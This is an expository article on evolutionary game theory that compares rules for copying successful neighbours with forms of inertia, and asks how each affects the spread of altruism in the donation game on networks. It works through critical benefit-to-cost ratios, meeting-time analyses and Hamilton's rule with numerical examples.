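# Copying better-performing neighbours versus resisting strategy change: which spreads altruism on networks

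## Altruism games on networks and the rules for changing strategy

Evolutionary game theory uses mathematics to study how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else is doing. Biologists first designed it to explain animal behaviour, and researchers now also use it to describe how ideas and habits spread among people (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010, *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*). Each player in these models has a strategy and earns a payoff from playing against others. Players may occasionally adopt someone else's strategy, but they do not work out the best move by reasoning. Strategies that earn high payoffs tend to spread.

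Altruism is a long-standing puzzle in game theory. An altruist gives up some of its own payoff to benefit someone else, so it earns less than a free rider in the same position. If players copy strategies that earn more, altruism should disappear. But people interact mostly with a limited circle of friends, relatives and colleagues, and altruists who interact largely with one another may earn enough to persist. Whether they do depends heavily on how players decide when to change their behaviour and whom to copy.

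### The donation game

In the donation game, the simplest model of altruism, two players each either cooperate or defect. A cooperator pays a cost c so that the other player receives a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector pays nothing but still receives b if the other player cooperates. The table shows what the row player earns, with the values for b = 8 and c = 1 in brackets.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
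|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c (7) | −c (−1) |
| **Defect** | b (8) | 0 (0) |

Whatever the other player does, defecting brings in c more than cooperating: 8 against 7, or 0 against −1. Yet two cooperators earn 7 each and two defectors earn nothing, so the choice that is better for each player leaves both worse off. (The public goods game extends the same dilemma to groups whose members share a common pot.)

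In a population of 100 where everyone plays everyone else, each player's payoff is its average over 99 games. If half the players cooperate, a cooperator meets 49 other cooperators and earns 8 × 49/99 − 1, or about 2.96, while a defector meets 50 cooperators and earns 8 × 50/99, or about 4.04. The gap is about 1.08. In a population of N players it is always c + b/(N − 1), however many cooperate, because a defector avoids the cost and has one more cooperator among its partners than a cooperator has. Defectors therefore always earn more than cooperators, but as defection spreads, the average payoff falls from 7, when everyone cooperates, towards 0. Nowak and colleagues use this "well-mixed" population as the baseline for judging the effects of social structure.

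### Networks, payoffs and fitness

On a network, each player occupies one node and plays only against its neighbours, the players it is linked to by a fixed pattern of links. A player's degree, d, is its number of neighbours. On a square grid where each player is linked to those above, below, left and right, d is 4. A network is regular when all players have the same degree, and most exact results concern regular networks. A well-mixed population of N players is the extreme case, in which every player is linked to all the others and d is N − 1.

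A player's direct neighbours are its first-order neighbours, and players two steps away are its second-order neighbours. On the square grid, each player has four first-order neighbours and eight second-order neighbours. Second-order neighbours never play each other unless the network also links them directly, but they share a neighbour who may later copy one of them.

A player plays the donation game with each neighbour separately, using the same strategy against all of them, and its payoff is the average over those games. With d = 4 neighbours, b = 8 and c = 1, each cooperating neighbour adds 2 to a player's payoff, and cooperating subtracts 1. Some researchers sum payoffs instead of averaging them, and *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) lists both conventions. On a regular network, summing only multiplies every payoff by d. The choice matters more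 where degrees differ, because summing gives well-connected players more games in which to gain b or lose c.

The next step converts payoff into fitness, which in a model of copying means how attractive a player is as someone to copy. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, use the formula

F = exp(δ × payoff),

where δ is the intensity of selection. The exponential keeps fitness positive even when a payoff is negative, so that fitness can always serve as a weight in a lottery. When δ is 0, everyone has a fitness of 1 and payoffs are irrelevant. When δ is 0.01, a player who earns 5 has a fitness of 1.05 against 1 for a player who earns nothing, so a third player choosing between them would copy the richer one only slightly more often. When δ is 2, the same comparison is about 22,000 to 1.

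Weak selection means that δ is close to 0, so payoffs only slightly affect whom a player copies. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, justify the assumption on the grounds that the game is just one of many contributions to a player's overall fitness. They write fitness as a constant baseline plus a small share of the payoff, which for small δ is nearly the same as the exponential. Weak selection is also popular partly because it often allows exact formulas, whereas work on stronger selection has to rely mainly on computer simulation.

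### Four ways to revise a strategy

An update rule specifies how strategies pass from one player to another. Four rules recur throughout the literature, and a small example shows how they differ. Eva is a defector on a network where everyone has four neighbours, with b = 8 and c = 1 as before. Two of her neighbours, Ada and Ben, cooperate, and the other two, Kit and Lou, defect. All four neighbours' earnings also depend on what their other neighbours do. To make the differences easier to see, δ is 0.1 here, ten times the value that Wang, Zhou and colleagues use in their simulations.

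| Player | Strategy | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | defects | 2 | 4 | 1.49 |
| Ada | cooperates | 3 | 5 | 1.65 |
| Ben | cooperates | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Kit | defects | 1 | 2 | 1.22 |
| Lou | defects | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

**Death-birth.** In the biological version, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Nowak and colleagues also read the rule as social learning, in which a random player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour, again in proportion to fitness. If Eva is chosen, she copies Ada with a probability of 1.65/4.98, or 33%, where 4.98 is the sum of her four neighbours' fitness. She copies Ben with a probability of 22%, Kit 25% and Lou 20%. She therefore has a 55% chance of becoming a cooperator, compared with 50% if payoffs did not count. Her own payoff of 4, the second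 highest of the five, does not affect the outcome.

**Imitation** uses the same lottery, but Eva is also a candidate. This raises the total fitness to 6.47, so she keeps her own strategy with a probability of 1.49/6.47, or 23%. Her chance of becoming a cooperator falls to 43%. It would be 40% if payoffs had no effect, since two of the five candidates cooperate.

Under **pairwise comparison**, Eva picks one neighbour at random, regardless of payoff, and a lottery between the two of them decides whose strategy she adopts. If she picks Ada, she switches with a probability of 1.65/(1.65 + 1.49), or 52%. If she picks Ben, the probability is 43%, so she may well copy him even though he earns much less than she does. Picking Kit or Lou changes nothing, because they defect too. Overall, she has a 24% chance of becoming a cooperator, slightly below the 25% she would have if payoffs did not count.

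Under the **birth-death** rule, a player is first chosen from the whole population with probability proportional to its fitness. Its strategy then replaces that of a random neighbour. Ada is about one and a half times as likely as Ben to be chosen, and if she is, there is a one in four chance that Eva is the neighbour who takes over her strategy.

Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, stress that birth-death and death-birth differ only in the order of the two events. Eva's case makes the difference concrete. Given that a neighbour's strategy does replace hers, it is a cooperator's strategy with the same probability under both rules, 55%. What changes is how often it happens. Under death-birth every player's turn comes equally often. Under birth-death a player with prosperous neighbours loses its strategy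 more often than a player with poor ones, so success matters in a contest that spans the entire population. (Variants exist as well. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* describes versions of both rules in which fitness affects who dies instead of who reproduces.)

Ohtsuki and colleagues compared the death-birth, imitation and birth-death rules and noted that they produce almost equivalent dynamics in an unstructured population, where everyone meets everyone, but very different outcomes on networks.

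### What it means for selection to favour cooperation

Under all four rules, players only adopt strategies that someone already has. So in a finite population on a connected network, chance will eventually eliminate one of the two strategies, after which nothing can change. The fixation probability is the chance that a new strategy, starting with a single player at a random place in the network, spreads to everybody. When δ is 0 and the network is regular, no player has an advantage over any other, so this probability is 1/N in a population of N players.

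Selection favours cooperation over defection if a lone cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over than a lone defector among cooperators. For the imitation rules that Wang, Zhou and colleagues study, this is equivalent under weak selection to another common test, whether the lone cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N. Both tests are comparative, so selection would favour cooperation if a lone cooperator took over 1.1% of the time and a lone defector 0.9%, even though the cooperator would still fail nearly 99% of the time. Differences this small take many trials to detect, and Ohtsuki and colleagues ran their simulation a million times for each setting, counting the runs in which the cooperator's strategy took over. Other researchers start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and ask whether the expected final share of cooperators is above one half.

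### Three things called inertia

Researchers use the word inertia for any reluctance to change strategy, but they model it in different ways, none of which is the same as a low intensity of selection (δ). In *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, Wang and Szolnoki (2023) distinguish intensity of selection, which measures how eagerly players follow high payoffs, from inertia, which measures how unwilling they are to change strategy, regardless of how well their current one pays off.

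One form of resistance is a fixed chance of not revising. Economists have long used similar rules. Norman (2006), in *Rapid Evolution under Inertia*, describes earlier models in which only some players adjust their behaviour in any given period, on the grounds that working out the best action is difficult or takes time and people usually repeat what they did before. If Eva sits out half her turns under death-birth, regardless of payoffs, her chance of becoming a cooperator on a given turn drops from 55% to 28%. When players revise one at a time and all skip equally often, this inertia lengthens the waits between changes but does not alter the changes, their order or any fixation probability. It can alter the outcome when many players revise at once, or when some skip more often than others.

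Another version is extra weight on one's own success. Wang, Zhou and colleagues express it as a personal weight θ, which runs from 0 (own success ignored) towards 1 (own success decisive). A revising player keeps its strategy with probability

θF / (θF + (1 − θ)F̄),

where F is its own fitness and F̄ is the average fitness of the neighbours it consults. If it does not keep its strategy, it copies one of those neighbours in proportion to fitness. Setting θ to 0 with all neighbours consulted gives death-birth. Setting it to 1/(d + 1), which is 0.2 for Eva, gives imitation. Setting it to 1/2 with a single random neighbour gives pairwise comparison. So three of the four rules are points on one scale, and birth-death is the exception.

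In this second version, a player's reluctance to change strategy depends only partly on her success. Suppose Eva's θ is 0.5 and she consults all four neighbours. She then keeps her strategy 55% of the time, but she would still keep it 45% of the time if she had earned nothing. Her success therefore accounts for only a small part of her resistance, and that part shrinks as selection weakens. Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki (2023), in *The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation*, use the same weight under the name "updating passivity", while Wang and Szolnoki multiply the revising player's own fitness by a constant factor, which has the same effect.

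Finally, inertia can be a cost of switching. Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, add such a cost to pairwise comparison. A player copies a random neighbour with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff + cost) / K]),

where K is the amount of noise in the decision. Ada earns 1 more than Eva. With no noise at all, Eva copies her if the cost of switching is below 1 and otherwise stays as she is. Norman gives reasons to think such costs are real: a firm that changes course may have to pay for setting up or shutting down, and even a player with no bills to pay has to learn the new strategy.

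With noise, the switching cost is mathematically the same as extra weight on one's own success, because it multiplies the player's own fitness by exp(cost/K). Without noise the two differ, because the cost creates a threshold and no player switches for a gain below it. An entire population can then keep its strategies even though some members would earn more by changing, which is the possibility Norman's paper explores.

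Inertia corresponds to what psychologists and economists call status-quo bias, the human tendency to keep a present choice because it is the present choice, even when an alternative looks at least as good. The evidence for status-quo bias comes from psychology, whereas inertia is a feature that a modeller puts into an equation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe a player's resistance to a neighbour's strategy as an instance of status-quo bias, and add that people cling to their behaviour especially when it has been successful. A personal weight captures this effect of success to some extent, but a fixed chance of not revising does not.

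Researchers disagree about whether copying successful neighbours or resisting strategy change helps altruism spread on networks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues hold that, in the donation game, altruism does best when players copy successful neighbours and ignore their own success. Others hold that reluctance to change can protect cooperators, a view based mostly on simulations in which payoffs strongly influence strategy changes. A third group doubts that people choose whom to copy by payoff, and *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* had already noted in 2010 that experiments with networks had not matched any of the available models.

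## The case for copying successful neighbours: competition two steps away

The case for copying successful neighbours began with a result from 2006. Ohtsuki and colleagues asked how large the benefit of helping has to be, relative to its cost, before selection favours cooperation on a network. For the death-birth rule, under which a revising player's own payoff plays no part, they found that on a large regular network selection favours cooperation if

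b/c > d.

If everyone has four neighbours, altruism spreads under death-birth updating only when an act of help is worth more than four times what the giver loses. Under imitation, where the revising player's own payoff also counts in the random choice of strategy, the ratio of benefit to loss has to exceed d + 2, where d is the number of neighbours. Under birth-death updating, no ratio is high enough.

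### Where the thresholds come from

The simplest network is a cycle, on which each player has two neighbours. When cooperation spreads from a single player on a cycle, the cooperators always form one unbroken block that changes only at its two ends, so Ohtsuki and colleagues could directly calculate its chance of taking over. For large cycles the threshold is 2 under death-birth and 4 under imitation. On other networks the cooperators usually break up into scattered groups, which can be arranged in too many ways for a direct calculation.

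For those networks Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, a method that tracks only how often two neighbours have the same strategy and estimates all larger patterns from those pairs. It works well under weak selection because two processes then run at very different speeds. Copying that is almost random quickly produces clumps of like-minded players, while the overall share of cooperators drifts slowly. For any given share of cooperators, p, the clumping settles at a predictable level: a cooperator's neighbour is also a cooperator with probability

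p + (1 − p)/(d − 1).

Suppose each player has d = 4 neighbours and half the players cooperate. A cooperator's neighbour then cooperates with probability two thirds, and a defector's neighbour with probability one third. If we exclude one neighbour of each, the cooperator has on average two cooperators among its other three neighbours, while the defector has one. This difference of exactly one cooperating neighbour holds for every d and every proportion p of cooperators, and the b/c > d rule follows from it.

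When a player about to revise its strategy has a cooperator on one side and a defector on the other, it has given both the same amount, so its contribution cancels out when their payoffs are compared. From their other neighbours, the cooperator receives b more than the defector, but it loses c for each of its d neighbours. The cooperator's total payoff over all games therefore exceeds the defector's by b − dc, which is positive when b/c is greater than d. With b = 8, c = 1 and d = 4, the cooperator earns 12 and the defector 8.

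Under birth-death, the competition that matters is between a neighbouring cooperator and defector. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, and the defector earns dc more because it gives none. In the example, the cooperator still earns 12 but the defector earns 16, and raising b raises both payoffs equally.

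Imitation falls in between. Defectors at the edge of a cluster of cooperators earn more than the cooperators there, so they are less likely to switch strategy when their own payoff counts. Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that imitation is equivalent to death-birth updating on a network where each player is also its own neighbour. A link from a player to itself counts twice toward that player's number of links, which is one way to see why the threshold rises from d to d + 2.

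They tested the rule on cycles, lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many neighbours. The populations had 100 or 500 players, who averaged 2 to 10 neighbours each, and selection was weak (an intensity of 0.01). They drew a new network every thousand runs so that the result would not depend on a single layout. The simulations agreed well with the rule, though a ratio just above d was not always enough. The mismatch was smaller with 500 players than with 100, and largest on random and scale-free networks with an average of ten neighbours. Some mismatch was to be expected, because pair approximation assumes a branching network without closed loops and a population much larger than d.

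### Who competes with whom

When Eva, a neighbour of the cooperator Ada from the earlier example, revises her strategy under death-birth, she copies Ada, Ben, Kit or Lou. Ada's payoff helps her strategy spread only if it compares well with the payoffs of the other three, who are all Ada's second-order neighbours. Ada's payoff does not matter when she revises her own strategy. Under death-birth, a cooperator therefore competes with its neighbours' other neighbours.

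Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, turned this observation into an exact result for weak selection. They showed that the expected change in the number of cooperators (weighted by degree, where degrees differ) depends on how each cooperator's payoff compares with the average payoff at the end of a random two-step walk, which goes from the cooperator to a random neighbour and then to a random neighbour of that neighbour. On a regular network, where each individual has d neighbours, one in d of these walks ends where it began, so the cooperator is compared with itself, which adds nothing to the payoff difference.

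A cooperator's payoff depends on its neighbours' strategies, which keep changing. Allen and colleagues handled this by tracing strategies backwards in time. A player copied its strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. When payoffs barely affect who gets copied, this history is a random walk on the network. Going back in time, two players' histories are separate until they reach the same player at the same time, and identical from there on. If they meet after the process began, the two players must have the same strategy.

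The meeting time of two players is the average number of steps that two such walks need to meet, if one of the walks, chosen at random, moves at each step. Allen and colleagues proved that it equals the expected time the two players spend with different strategies before one strategy takes over. Let T be the expected time until the takeover, and let t1, t2 and t3 be the average meeting times of players at the two ends of random walks of one, two and three steps. Selection favours cooperation if

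−cT + b(T − t1) > −c(T − t2) + b(T − t3).

The left side is a cooperator's payoff. It pays c for the whole time T and receives b while its neighbour also cooperates, which is for a time T − t1. The right side is the payoff of a player two steps away. That player pays c only while it cooperates too (T − t2), and receives b while its own neighbours, who are three steps from the first cooperator, are cooperating (T − t3). T cancels out, and the condition becomes b(t3 − t1) > c × t2. If t3 is larger than t1, the critical ratio is therefore

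(b/c)* = t2 / (t3 − t1).

The difference t3 − t1 measures how much more a cooperator's neighbours resemble it than its rivals' neighbours do. If the difference is large, most of the cooperators' help goes to other cooperators and not to their rivals.

The formula applies to any connected network, including those in which some players have many more neighbours than others. Researchers previously had only simulations, approximations and a few special cases for such networks. The meeting times come from solving a set of linear equations, one for each pair of players, which a computer can do exactly for networks of realistic size. The result strictly holds only in the limit of weak selection, but in simulations Allen and colleagues found it highly accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by up to 2.5%, a figure they took from an experiment on cooperation in yeast.

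### Two contests on a regular network

On a regular network, the meeting times depend only on the population size N and the degree d. Two walks that start from the same player take N steps on average to meet again. After the first step they are at neighbouring players, so t1 = N − 1. For longer walks, Allen and colleagues showed that each meeting time equals the previous one plus N times the chance that the shorter walk ends where it began, minus 1. A one-step walk never ends where it began, so t2 = N − 2. A two-step walk does so with probability 1/d, so t3 = N − 3 + N/d.

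For 100 players with six neighbours each, t1 is 99, t2 is 98 and t3 is about 113.7. Here t2 is lower than t1 because one two-step walk in six returns to its starting point, where the meeting time is zero. Among two-step walks that end at another player, the average meeting time is about 118.

These numbers are enough to compare a cooperator with its rivals at each distance.

**The first-order contest** sets a cooperator against a direct neighbour. The neighbour pays c for a time T − t1 and receives b for a time T − t2. Subtracting its payoff from the cooperator's leaves b(t2 − t1) − c × t1, or

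−b − c(N − 1).

Both terms are negative, so a cooperator always loses this contest on average, and a larger benefit increases the loss. With b = 8 and c = 1 the result is −8 − 99 = −107. Neither term depends on the degree d. Dividing the result by N − 1 gives −(c + b/(N − 1)), or −1.08 in this example, which equals a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's in a well-mixed population. Compared with its direct neighbours, a cooperator on a regular network therefore does no better than it would if everybody played everybody. Wang and colleagues explain this intuitively by noting that every neighbour of a cooperator has at least one cooperating neighbour, the cooperator itself. Clustering brings a cooperator more help, but its neighbours receive that help as well.

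**The second-order contest** sets a cooperator against a player two steps away. Here the difference is b(t3 − t1) − c × t2, or

b(N/d − 2) − c(N − 2).

The first term is positive whenever N is more than twice d, so cooperators can win if b is large enough. In the example, the expression equals 8 × 14.67 − 98, or about +19.3. Neither strategy is favoured when b/c = 98/14.67, or 6.68, which is the critical ratio Wang and colleagues report for a network of this size and degree. This is somewhat above the value of 6 that Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule gives for a very large population.

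Writing the same expression as N(b/d − c) − 2(b − c) makes the gap between 6 and 6.68 easier to understand. The first part is positive when b/c is greater than d, which is the 2006 rule. The second part is a penalty for finite population size, and it becomes negligible relative to the first as N grows. With 100 players, the first part is 33.3 and the penalty is 14.

The score also determines the size of a lone cooperator's advantage. Allen and colleagues' formula for the fixation probability on a regular network is 1/N plus δ/(2N) times the second-order score. If δ is 0.01, a score of 19.3 raises a lone cooperator's chance of taking over from 1% to about 1.10%, and lowers a lone defector's chance to about 0.90%.

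On a regular network, death-birth updating involves only second-order competition and birth-death updating only first-order competition, which is why Ohtsuki and colleagues found such different outcomes for two similar-looking rules. Rules under which players weigh their own success involve both kinds. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, a 2026 paper, also describes second-order competition as the key to the evolution of cooperation.

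Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, worked out when selection favours cooperation for every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors, not just a single cooperator. Birth-death never favours cooperation from any of them. Under death-birth, the critical ratio approaches d for every arrangement as the population grows, but in small populations the arrangement can matter a lot. If N is more than twice d, two cooperators who start next to each other always have a lower critical ratio than a lone one, but adding cooperators in the wrong places can make it harder for selection to favour cooperation. On a network of nine players with four neighbours each, the critical ratio for a lone cooperator is 28, yet there is a starting arrangement with more cooperators from which selection cannot favour cooperation at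 any ratio.

### Helping relatives and competing with them

Biologists had come across the same problem long before anyone studied games on networks. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, proposed that evolution favours behaviour that increases an organism's inclusive fitness, which counts effects on the organism itself and effects on its relatives, weighted by their degree of relatedness, r. Evolution therefore favours helping a relative if r × b is greater than c, where b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. This condition is now known as Hamilton's rule. The paper also introduced the idea of a "viscous" population, one whose members move little from where they were born. Neighbours in such a population tend to be relatives, and Hamilton expected helpful traits to be most common in the species with the most viscous populations.

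A network on which players copy only their neighbours is viscous in this sense. Neighbours are "related" because they probably got their strategy from the same source, even if no genes are involved. Ohtsuki and colleagues noted that b/c > d has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with 1/d in place of r. A player's fate is more closely tied to that of each neighbour when it has fewer neighbours.

However, relatives who live close together also compete with one another for space and food. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, analysed a population divided into patches and found that the two effects of limited movement exactly cancel. Relatives receive help more often, but the help enables them to crowd out other relatives, so local altruism gains nothing overall. Other researchers had already seen signs of this in a simulation. Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous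 populations revisited*, dispute that the cancellation is exact, even in the island model, a standard model of a population divided into groups. But if the two effects even roughly cancel, limited movement alone cannot explain altruism, and it becomes puzzling that death-birth should favour it on networks.

In *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, Grafen and Archetti (2008) resolved the puzzle by asking who leaves fewer offspring when an act of help succeeds. In a population of fixed size, one individual can leave more offspring only if others leave fewer. They call those who leave fewer the "circle of compensation", and whether altruism spreads depends on how far this circle lies from the individual who received the help.

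Suppose that Ada helps Eva. Under birth-death, Eva is then more likely to reproduce, and her offspring replaces one of her direct neighbours, who may be Ada or another player likely to share Ada's strategy. Under death-birth, Eva's higher payoff improves her chances of filling the empty place when one of her neighbours dies. She competes for it with the dead player's other neighbours, who are two steps from her, so the loss falls on them. If Ada and Eva have no neighbours in common, Ada is not among these competitors, and they are less closely related to Ada than Eva is.

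Grafen and Archetti then showed that when individuals die and are replaced one at a time, compensation one step away exactly cancels the benefit of living among relatives. Limited movement then slows selection against altruism but does not change its direction. This matches the first-order contest, where the cooperator's disadvantage was the same as in a well-mixed population. When compensation falls two steps away, the cancellation is incomplete and altruism towards neighbours can spread. In a large population, an individual should then value a neighbour roughly according to the chance that one of them will replace the other. On a regular network this chance is 1/d, as in the 2006 rule.

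On this account, the two rules affect altruism differently because individuals compete over different distances, and the order of birth and death that gives the rules their names does not matter in itself. Grafen and Archetti's argument also shows that the case for copying assumes only one individual is replaced at a time. If the whole population is replaced at once, the point of balance moves from one step to two, and competition two steps away is no longer enough to favour altruism. This suggests that death-birth copying among people helps altruists when people reconsider their behaviour at different times, but would not if they all did so at once.

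### Networks on which copying does not help

The formula for regular networks stops working as a condition for cooperation when each player has half the population or more as neighbours, because the benefit term in the second-order contest, b(N/d − 2), is then zero or negative. In a dense network, a cooperator's rivals are usually also its neighbours or share most of its neighbours, so its help reaches them too. The table shows the critical ratio under death-birth updating for two population sizes.

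| Neighbours per player (d) | Critical b/c, N = 100 | Critical b/c, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.02 |
| 6 | 6.68 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.18 |
| 25 | 49.0 | 26.3 |
| 40 | 196 | 43.4 |
| 50 | none | 55.4 |

With 100 players, the threshold stays close to d only up to about ten neighbours, then climbs steeply. When help must be worth 196 times its cost, altruism has hardly better prospects than when no benefit is large enough.

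Copying can also fail to favour cooperation on a network whose players have few neighbours on average. In a star, one player at the hub is linked to all the others (the leaves), which are linked only to the hub. The average degree is just under 2, yet Allen and colleagues found that selection under death-birth cannot favour cooperation on a star, however large the benefit. When the hub revises its strategy, all the leaves compete to be copied. They all receive the same help because the hub is their only neighbour, so a cooperating leaf always does worse than a defecting one by c. When a leaf revises, it can only copy the hub. In terms of meeting times, every walk with an odd number of steps leads from the hub to a leaf or from a leaf to the hub, so t3 equals t1 and the critical ratio is infinite. The same applies to a network of two groups in which everyone is linked to all members of the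 other group and to nobody in their own, because any two members of a group are rivals with identical neighbours.

Small changes to a star network can allow selection to favour cooperation. When two large stars are linked at their hubs, selection favours cooperation once b/c exceeds 2.5. Leaves always copy their hub, so each star tends to end up with a single strategy. Members of a cooperating star then earn about b − c each, and members of a defecting star earn about nothing, so the hubs can respond to a difference in success between the strategies. If many stars are joined by linking every hub to every other, the threshold falls towards 1.5. This is below the average degree of 2, so b/c > d is not a necessary condition for networks in general. Linking the leaves of a single star in pairs also allows selection to favour cooperation, but only when b/c exceeds 8.

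Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million random networks, which they generated with ten different methods and most of which had 100 to 150 players. The ratio was positive for 71% of them, meaning that selection under death-birth favours cooperation if the benefit is large enough. It was negative for nearly all the rest, so copying cannot help cooperation on those networks, but selection can favour spite, which means reducing one's own payoff to harm others. Cooperation became more difficult as the average degree rose, and eventually impossible.

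The average degree was only a rough guide to the threshold, however. Every positive threshold in the sample was higher than the network's average degree, sometimes by a large margin, and networks with the same average degree could have very different thresholds. Even a complete list of how many neighbours each player has does not determine the threshold, since Allen and colleagues found pairs of six-player networks with identical lists and different thresholds. Very small networks are particularly unfavourable. Only one of the six possible connected networks of four players (a simple line) has a positive threshold, compared with 400 of the 853 networks of seven players.

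The figure of 71% describes the mixture of networks that Allen and colleagues chose to generate, and a mixture with denser networks would have produced a lower share. It is not an estimate for human societies. They did also calculate thresholds for a few real networks:

| Network | People | Average degree | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American health study | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 |
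| Facebook friendships | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Co-authors of physics papers on gravity and cosmology | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

All three thresholds are positive, which supports the case for copying, but they are also high. Few everyday favours are worth 48 times what the giver gives up, and even 8 times is a lot. These calculations treat all links as equally strong, but most people have a few close relationships and many loose ones.

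Allen and colleagues found that unequal link weights can greatly lower the benefit-to-cost ratio above which cooperation spreads. Suppose every player in a large population has one close partner and five ordinary neighbours. Ordinary links have weight 1 and the close link has weight w, which determines both how much the game with that partner counts and how likely the player is to copy them. If w is 1, all six links are equal and the threshold is 6. If w is 10, the threshold falls to about 2.1, and as w increases further it approaches 1, where any help worth more than it costs can spread. Close partnerships can even make cooperation possible in a population of 100 where everyone is linked to everyone else, if each player's link to their partner has more than 12 times the weight of each of their other links.

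## The case against weighing one's own success

Death-birth updating, under which players ignore their own payoff, can favour cooperation on a regular network, but pairwise comparison, under which a player gives its own payoff as much weight as a neighbour's, never favours it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues wanted to know why two ways of copying successful neighbours lead to different results, so they worked out how the critical ratio changes as one rule gradually turns into the other.

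### One rule with two settings

Wang, Zhou and colleagues treat the classical copying rules as one rule with two settings: the personal weight θ, introduced earlier as a form of inertia, and s, the number of neighbours a revising player consults. The player picks these neighbours at random, and they share the remaining weight equally, so each counts for (1 − θ)/s. The probability that player i copies a particular neighbour j among them is

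(1 − θ)F_j / [(1 − θ)ΣF + θsF_i],

where F_i and F_j are the fitness of the two players and ΣF is the total fitness of the s neighbours. If i copies none of them, it keeps its strategy.

Suppose Eva, the defector from the earlier example, has a personal weight of 0.5 and happens to consult Ada, a cooperator, and Kit, a defector. Ada's fitness is 1.65, Kit's is 1.22 and Eva's is 1.49. Eva has a 28% chance of copying Ada, a 21% chance of copying Kit and a 51% chance of keeping her own strategy. Her other two neighbours do not influence this turn.

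Death-birth has s = d and θ = 0. When θ is 1/(s + 1), a player's own fitness counts as much as that of each neighbour it consults, and the formula simplifies to F_j / (F_i + ΣF). This gives imitation when s = d and pairwise comparison when s = 1, so those two rules differ only in how many neighbours the player consults. If s = 1 and θ = 0, the player always adopts the strategy of the one neighbour it consults, so payoffs have no effect.

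Wang, Zhou and colleagues also checked whether consulting fewer neighbours is equivalent to the old imitation rule with a different weight on oneself. They found that it generally is not, even under weak selection. The two rules match when players consult all their neighbours, and otherwise only at one value of θ for each s.

### Three contests over one strategy

Whether Ada's cooperation spreads depends on what happens when she revises her own strategy and when a neighbour revises and may copy her. Together, these two kinds of event involve three contests.

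When Ada revises, her payoff competes with those of the neighbours she consults, and a high payoff makes her more likely to remain a cooperator. When Eva revises and consults Ada, Ada's payoff competes with Eva's. Both are first-order contests with weight θ. If Eva also consults other neighbours, who are Ada's second-order neighbours, Ada's payoff competes with theirs too, with weight 1 − θ. If Ada is one of the s neighbours Eva consults, Eva also consults any other given neighbour with probability (s − 1)/(d − 1).

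Let u0 be a cooperator's expected payoff, u1 that of a random direct neighbour, and u2 that of a player at the end of a random two-step walk. Under weak selection, cooperation is favoured over defection if

2θ(s/d)(u0 − u1) + (1 − θ)((s − 1)/(d − 1))(u0 − u2) > 0.

The 2 is there because there are two first-order contests, and s/d is the chance that a revising player consults a given neighbour. Dividing by s/d gives a simpler form,

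2θ(u0 − u1) + Q(u0 − u2) > 0, where Q = (1 − θ)(s − 1)d / (s(d − 1)).

Q is the weight of second-order competition. It equals 1 − θ when players consult all their neighbours and 0 when they consult only one.

To find the payoff differences, Wang, Zhou and colleagues traced strategies back in time, as Allen and colleagues had done for death-birth. A personal weight makes players switch less often, which lengthens all the meeting times by the same factor and so does not affect the comparison. The two scores from the analysis of death-birth therefore still apply: −b − c(N − 1) for the first-order contest and b(N/d − 2) − c(N − 2) for the second-order contest. Inserting them and solving for b/c gives the general critical ratio:

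(b/c)* = [2θ(N − 1) + Q(N − 2)] / [Q(N/d − 2) − 2θ].

If the denominator is zero or negative, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

### How quickly the threshold rises

In the example with 100 players, six neighbours each, b = 8 and c = 1, a cooperator's first-order score is −107 and its second-order score is +19.3. If everybody consults all six neighbours, the combined score is

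2θ × (−107) + (1 − θ) × 19.3.

The score is 19.3 when θ, the weight given to one's own success, is 0, and it falls to zero when θ is about 0.083. A weight of one twelfth is therefore enough to cancel the advantage that death-birth gives to altruists. Under the imitation rule, where θ is 1/7, the score is −14. With a selection intensity of 0.01, a lone cooperator then has about a 0.93% chance of taking over the population, compared with 1.10% under death-birth and 1% if payoffs had no effect. The critical ratio is 9.14 under imitation and 6.68 under death-birth.

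A small θ does this much damage because the first-order loss is more than five times as large as the second-order gain, and the loss counts twice.

The formula becomes simpler in a large population. Dividing the condition by N and dropping the terms that vanish as N grows leaves −2θc + Q(b/d − c) > 0, so cooperation is favoured if

b/c > d(1 + 2θ/Q).

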